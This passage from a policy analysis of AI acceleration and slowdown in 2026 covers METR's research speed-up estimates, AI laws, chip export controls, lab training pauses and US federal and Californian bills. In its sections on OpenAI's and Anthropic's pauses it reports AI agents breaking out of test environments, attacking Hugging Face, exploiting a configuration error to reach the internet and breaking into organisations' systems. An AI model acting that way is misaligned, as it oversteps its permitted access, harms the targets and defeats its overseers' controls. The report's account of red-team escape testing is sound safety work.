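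Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic cut parts of the roughly 100-page report METR submitted, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled the debate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

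The missing bottleneck analysis is the most serious gap in judging the effect of technical limits. METR tentatively found no major obstacle in the coming year, including in compute for experiments, but nobody outside the two organisations can check whether experiments are already getting scarce.

### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies a model), Zvi reports. It raised the figure to 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is 1.9, and Infobae attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models that METR included.

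Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using two different comparisons. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, while the August statement compares it with what the pace would be today without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, then 0.72 of the increase comes from AI and 0.18 from other causes. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18, so AI multiplies it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. METR's central figures therefore also imply that AI alone has not doubled the pace. AI would have doubled it only if the pace had risen to about 2.7 times its past level, near the top of METR's interval.

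However, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, as quoted by KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Company estimates of this kind have gone out of date within weeks in 2026, and all the revisions so far have been upward.

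### Staff reports, code counts and OpenAI's agents

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. According to The Indian Express, those using the most capable internal model said in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

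People tend to overestimate such gains. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research showing that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the same research to argue that AI help was probably too small to explain the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had told the company that this model made them about four times as productive.

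Even if AI really made individuals 12 times as fast, the company as a whole might only roughly double its pace. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes only the other half 12 times as fast, the project finishes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8 times as fast.

Counting code avoids the bias of self-reports but can exaggerate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If each line is worth as much as before, he finds that every standard economic model he tried puts the gain per researcher from coding agents above twofold. Not all his colleagues agree, and AI-written code may well be wordier, which would make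 each line worth less. But with labour given two thirds of the weight, a twofold gain per researcher speeds up progress by 2^(2/3), or 1.6 times, which matches the effect of AI implied by METR's central figures.

OpenAI's evidence points in the same direction but doesn't measure the overall pace. Its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but that doesn't show how much research they add. In August, agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday, which allows a rough estimate of the speed-up. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research labour would have grown to 4.1 times the human total, and progress would be about 2.6 times as fast. If it were worth a quarter as much, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. The lower figure seems more realistic, because the agents still needed frequent human help.

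### Could the loop sustain itself?

The loop can double the pace of progress and still be far too weak to keep going without human researchers and new chips. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but argues that autonomy alone wouldn't cause an explosion because the AI would still face diminishing returns. In the growth model, this means r is too low.

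If his measure of strength works like the series described earlier, each improvement now leads to a further improvement 0.1 to 0.2 times its size. The series then totals between 1.1 and 1.25, so the loop would add at most a quarter to any advance that people make. That is much weaker than the two thirds in the example, where AI did all the research.

Naam's evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's records for January to July 2026. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. At that rate, an agent would get through 20 such tasks in a row about 5% of the time. He also cites Anthropic's chart of its research work, in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

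Naam's calculation predates METR's study, and some of the data have changed since. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks by October, which should make the loop stronger than he estimated. But his objection that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real research also applies to METR's estimate, which relies on benchmarks. METR and Naam could both be right, because METR found a faster pace on tasks that software can grade, while Naam doubts that models can do the rest of the job.

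In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, economists at METR, presented a paper on the same threshold, which models whether feedback could become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. As of 16 November, METR's *Notes*, its running list of informal research, contained no follow-up by either of them on the Anthropic findings. A follow-up would be valuable because r can't be calculated from the size of a speed-up at one moment. One would have to know how much the pace rises with each new generation of models and how much more research each further gain requires.

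Others read the trend as a warning. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who had been sceptical earlier in the year and whose extension of Anthropic's chart has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and automating nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates assume that AI takes over the last and hardest parts of the work as steadily as it took over the first. One reason to doubt this is that the agents whose research papers were rejected by Kirgis and colleagues' graders failed at choosing and abandoning ideas, a skill that fully automated research would require.

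### Less time for either brake

Even a loop that doesn't sustain itself can affect whether progress outruns its limits. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is four years away at the pace before October 2025. A law that takes two years to pass and enforce would then arrive with two years to spare. The table shows how much of that margin remains at faster paces.

| Pace of progress | Time to the milestone | Left after a two-year legislative process |
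|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1.4 times | 2 years 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.9 times | 2 years 1 month | about 1 month |

The four years are only an illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to technical limits. A credit squeeze that began in November 2026 would mainly affect data centres due to open in 2028 or later. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, developers would reach the milestone in early 2029, so the missing capacity would not have slowed them for long.

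As AI labour becomes plentiful, compute for experiments is likely to become the scarcest input to research. A shortage of skilled staff would matter less, but a shortage of chips, power or money would leave AI agents with more ideas than they could test. Regulators could also slow the research by capping the compute used for experiments, or by requiring a waiting period before a new model starts to help build its successor.

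How much technical limits slow AI depends on whether AI's improvements to itself lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. If they don't, progress will keep depending on new chips, and a shortage could slow it sharply without any law. If they do, AI could keep improving quickly on the chips that companies already own. Halting chip production would then do little to stop it, and governments would have to limit how companies use their existing chips.

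## How much have laws and pauses slowed AI so far?

As of early December 2026, governments and companies have delayed several AI models by weeks or months, but have not sharply slowed AI progress. Most restraints postponed a release or a single training run while research continued. The main AI laws require developers to document, test and report on their models, but don't limit the models' capabilities. US export controls on chips are more restrictive, and have probably helped keep Chinese models more than half a year behind American ones.

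### What AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, they must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

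California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An Illinois law, also in force since January 2026, regulates the use of AI rather than its development. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants.

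None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. The compute thresholds only determine which developers have to comply. xAI's Grok 4 used about 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's, and a developer that meets the laws' requirements may train a far larger model.

The closest thing to a limit is the European Commission's power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. That could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but the developer could still use it elsewhere to help build the next one. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed it.

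The penalties are also too small to change a large developer's plans, at least in California. The maximum fine there is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every 11 minutes at its May 2026 revenue rate. Companies also write their own safety plans. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies may submit one document for the law and follow another.

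The US government has delayed models more directly, without a new AI law. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials found that it had similar capabilities. These binding restrictions limited access to some of the most capable models in the world, but METR found that Anthropic's progress on unreleased models was accelerating in the meantime.

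### Pauses on data centres

Limits on data centres could slow AI because developers need their computing power to train models and run experiments. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and some local governments have temporarily banned construction. So far, the effect on total capacity is too small to see. On 11 November, Epoch AI reported that additions of AI computing capacity were still doubling every nine months.

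That is not surprising after three months. A pause on approvals doesn't affect data centres that already have a connection, and companies can move a blocked project to another county or state. New sites have long lead times, so any loss of capacity would appear mainly in 2027 and 2028.

UBS's estimate that construction pauses put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk is a forecast, not a measured loss. But it allows a rough calculation of the most that such pauses might do. The world's stock of AI compute has been tripling each year, so each year's additions are twice the existing stock. If companies lost 30% of those additions worldwide, the stock would grow by a factor of

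1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4

instead of 3. Measured in powers of ten, that is about 20% slower. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, AI progress as a whole would also be about 20% slower, well short of the 50% that counts as a sharp slowdown. To halve the growth of compute, governments would have to block about 63% of the additions worldwide. This would also have to last, since a company that opens a data centre a year late still adds the capacity in the end.

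### US chip controls on China

Export controls are the strongest test so far of a binding restriction on AI, because they have been in place for years and limit an input developers cannot easily replace. They cover finished chips, the memory that goes into them, and the machines that make them.

Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to the careers and research nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Since December 2024, US rules have also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. The rest rely on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Other US rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies.

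As a result, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. But the gap in the compute that companies can use is much smaller, at about 16-fold, because Chinese companies also get American chips:

- **Legal purchases.** In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits.
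- **Smuggling.** One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Some of the smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
- **Renting.** US rules don't stop Chinese companies from renting top chips in data centres abroad, and this is the largest channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

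80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. China would then have three times the compute its own chips could supply, which is enough to explain the difference between a 50-fold gap and a 16-fold one.

Stricter enforcement can close some of these channels. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

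### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of how far China lags behind the US in AI differ mainly in whether they count models that American companies have built but not released. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months, based on public release dates, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds about two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of what the lag would be if it depended only on compute.

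| Basis of the estimate | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Scores on dozens of AI tests (80,000 Hours) | 6.5 months |
| Public release dates (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average |
| Release dates plus time held internally (ChinaTalk) | about 9 months |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | 6 to 12 months |
| Compute alone (Institute for Progress) | about 13 months |

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap. In distillation, a developer trains its model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If a 16-fold difference in compute produces a 13-month gap, a fourfold difference produces half that gap, because 4 × 4 = 16. Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips would.

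ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger, because Chinese companies can also buy training data and reinforcement-learning tasks more cheaply once these are a few months old. Some of this benefit may soon shrink. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the lag then grows towards 13 months, that would be good evidence that copying had hidden much of the effect of the chip shortage.

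### Why the controls don't explain the whole lag

Chinese developers would probably have less compute than their American rivals even without export controls, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose they could buy any chip but could afford only a quarter as much compute as their American rivals. By the Institute for Progress's reasoning, that shortfall alone would put them 6.5 months behind, and the controls would account for only the other 6.5 of the 13 months. The fourfold gap is only an illustration, and nobody can observe how much compute Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

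China's own policy has also limited its AI companies' access to chips. In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told the companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. Any compute they gave up as a result was not due to US controls.

Even if the controls caused the entire lag, the lag would not show that they had slowed Chinese AI sharply. Chinese models were about six months behind the leading American ones in late 2026, almost two years after the Chinese company DeepSeek first came close to them. If the lag stays about the same, Chinese models are improving about as fast as American ones. The pace of improvement at the frontier has more than doubled since 2024, so China's has probably risen a lot too.

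The controls probably haven't slowed the global frontier either. American companies are short of chips, and Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027. When a chip can't go to China, someone else buys it, usually an American customer. The controls have mostly shifted compute from Chinese developers to others. A rule that reduced everyone's compute could have a different effect, because the leading developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

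### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In mid-July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and later lifted this restriction one workload at a time.

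On 18 August, OpenAI gave details of a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

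In a second incident in September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Of all the pauses, this one came closest to stopping research as a whole, because OpenAI's researchers lost the agents they rely on as well as the training runs.

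The new security requirements may have delayed OpenAI more than the official pauses did. OpenAI says the requirements significantly delayed frontier research, and many Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that a quarter of production engineering projects stopped for a time so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

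OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the compute needed to run it. Even if this applied to all of the company's compute, which it doesn't, it would set OpenAI back only about seven weeks, because its compute has been growing about fourfold a year and grows by 20% in that time. The delay would stay at seven weeks even as monitoring continued, because usable compute would keep growing at the same rate.

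### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic's longest delay postponed the release of a model that already existed. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the company held back Claude Mythos from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing.

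On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, harder to steal. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

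The table separates the pauses by what they delayed.

| When in 2026 | Who acted | What stopped | For how long | Type of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | about 4 months | Release |
| Summer | US government | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | several weeks | Release |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | 2 weeks | Training |
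| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | start date not given | One run |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | several weeks | Part of training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Most frontier research |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | at least 6 weeks | One run |
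| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | no end date | Release |

Other announcements have not slowed AI yet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

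### Why a six-week delay may cost only a few days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland says the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because the company's research continues. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has not stopped smaller-scale experiments and that they will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms to use when the run starts. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 14% in six weeks, so a January run would get more out of the same chips than a November run. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, and the following generation need not start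 late.

The company mainly loses the help its researchers would have had from the new model during those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the existing ones do, going without it for 42 days would set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days. The 6% was chosen to match the AI Futures Project's result, but the example shows how a long delay to one run can have a small effect on progress. The loss would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher, or if Anthropic delayed every later model as well.

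Amodei calls the six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because a company that releases a model six weeks late can lose a valuable commercial lead even if the delay barely changes when AI reaches a dangerous level.

Outsiders also can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog still believes the company changed its schedule, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the prospectus doesn't show how much research continued during the delay, which matters more for the pace of progress than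 the start date.

Independent evaluators inside the company could check both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and has committed to giving them access similar to an employee's. Zvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### The combined effect of the pauses

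The pauses were much too short to amount to a sharp slowdown. Halving a year's progress would take a complete stop of six months. If OpenAI had made no progress during its two-week and 11-day pauses, it would have lost 25 days, or 7% of a year. Anthropic would have lost 12% in its six-week pause. But both companies continued at least some of their research.

Public scores show no slowdown either. Claude Fable 5.2's November record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was above the trend. The summer pauses may still have had an effect, because the score might have been higher without them. Anthropic has also postponed a model until January, but that delay couldn't affect public scores until well into 2027.

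## Will governments impose binding limits in time?

The pauses of 2026 delayed developers by only days or weeks, and the laws in force don't limit capability, so policy would need new law to slow AI sharply. In early December 2026, such a law looks possible but unlikely to arrive in time. US lawmakers may well give officials the power to stop a single dangerous model in 2027, but a rule that slows every leading developer is much less likely. President Trump opposes such a rule, and the most promising alternative, a law in California, would normally take effect in January 2028, two months before OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher.

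### What the federal bills would allow

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Most of it concerns disclosure and audits, but one section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

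A catastrophic risk here means a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The power is therefore an emergency measure against a single model and could not slow the industry as a whole. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

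*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version, which adds recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) as a category of catastrophic risk. That might allow emergency orders against a company whose AI was close to building its own successors. But a week later Trahan had published no bill text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

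The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers only systems companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an internal test of an unreleased model. Unreleased models are also the ones companies use to speed up their research.

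Only the most radical bills would directly limit capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level AI department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Their bill would halt advanced development until a federal agency existed to oversee it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research. METR's evidence suggests that today's models already meet that criterion.

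The table shows what each measure could do and the earliest date it could bind.

| Measure | Power to slow development | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspend or restrict one model, for up to 90 days per order | Early 2027 for emergency orders, mid-2027 for audit rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | About April 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development, ban superintelligence | Early 2027 |
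| California's proposals | Cap recursive self-improvement, order emergency shutdowns | Spring 2027 with a two-thirds vote, otherwise January 2028 |
| White House accord | None | None, because it is voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | None | None |

The federal dates depend on Congress passing each bill before 3 January, when the current Congress ends and unfinished bills lapse, and on the emergency powers applying at once. This is very unlikely. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but called the process "frustratingly slow". If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, its 180-day deadlines for new rules would fall at the end of that year.

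### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats in November and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so an AI bill would need four Republican senators if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with every Democrat it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

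In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but would struggle to reach two thirds unless its sponsors weakened it until it did little. He favours a slowdown, which makes his pessimism more credible. He suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. That route suits popular measures like whistleblower protection better than a limit on the whole industry.

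Congress is already trying to impose binding limits on chips. House leaders of both parties support adding export restrictions to the defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The AI law most likely to pass this winter would therefore slow Chinese developers rather than the American ones at the frontier.

Democrats also disagree about who should write AI law. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

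### The White House and Beijing

Trump has called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that no law requires the companies to follow. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

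Yet the same administration used export controls against two Anthropic models in the summer, and in July it was considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees US stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The executive can therefore restrict a model faster than any legislature can. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that the government's existing powers may be legally questionable, were not written for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. A company could challenge a long restriction in court on those grounds.

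The dialogue between the U.S. and China creates no power to slow AI development. The two governments agreed in September to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Eleven days before the announcement, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry had accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. A treaty would need agreed limits and a way to check them, and neither government has proposed either.

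### California's route around Washington

California is the most likely place for a binding limit on the pace of AI progress. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The state would need those figures to enforce a cap.

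Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that from January he will work with them on the recommendations. California bills usually take effect the following January. A bill can take effect sooner if two thirds of both houses vote for an urgency clause (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Democrats held that many seats in the legislature elected in 2024, so the obstacle is agreement within the party. Officials would then still have to choose a cap and defend it.

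Such a law would have a wide reach. The governor's office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. However, a company could try to move its research elsewhere.

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is the main legal threat to state AI laws. In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation. The next month he signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order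 can't block a state, which only Congress or the courts can do.

Congress has moved away from broad pre-emption. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That would have blocked a Californian cap. The July bill bars new state obligations only on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so a cap might survive it. Trahan's November outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. With Democrats controlling both houses from January, a lawsuit is a bigger danger to a Californian cap than a federal statute.

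### How long laws take

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 show how long it can take to turn a proposal into an enforceable rule. SB 53 was California's second attempt, after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) gives the main dates for California.

| Step | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
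| First proposal | April 2021 | February 2024 (SB 1047) |
| Veto | none | September 2024 |
| Final approval | May 2024 | September 2025 (SB 53) |
| First duties for frontier developers | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Authorities can impose fines | August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Total time | 5 years 3 months | 1 year 11 months |

The European Commission's proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. Companies would also resist a limit on what they may build more strongly than they resisted either of these laws.

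If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 50-fold in the 23 months California took. A capability threshold in the first draft of a bill could be far out of date before the law takes effect. But a rule written in haste may lock in a focus on the wrong problem. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as an answer to this dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. That approach is reasonable if there is time to write them.

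Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. In 2024 it took seven weeks to pass a law forcing the sale or ban of TikTok. But Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after the January 2025 deadline, and the app stayed available until its owner completed a deal a year later.

The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because it would authorise emergency orders without requiring them, and the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce. Even if Congress overrode a veto, the power might go unused until the next president takes office in January 2029. A cap or waiting period written into the statute would depend less on the administration's willingness to act, though someone would still have to enforce it.

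### Who wants a law

Polls show broad support for regulation. In an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Wiblin cites figures showing that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five want safety rules even if they slow development.

It is less clear how much voters care. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the Republican defeat. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question did not separate fear of AI from anger about electricity bills and land. Voters have acted most directly on their concerns about bills and land, by passing more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

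Incidents have moved politicians more than polls have. Wiblin says the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that changing Trump's mind or overriding him would take another event at least as shocking.

Many of the people building AI also want a law. More than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed a statement in July asking governments to support an international effort to manage automated AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The House bill that responded to the statement would only monitor the trend. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's September call to slow down. The usual reason they don't slow down on their own, given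 in Rodriguez (2026), is that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so the rules have to apply to everyone at once.

Their support has limits, and endorsing a slowdown in general commits a company to much less than endorsing a bill with a numerical limit. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft backs independent evaluators but wants the benefits of AI to spread faster. OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet lobbied against even SB 53 in 2025.

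### Who is against it

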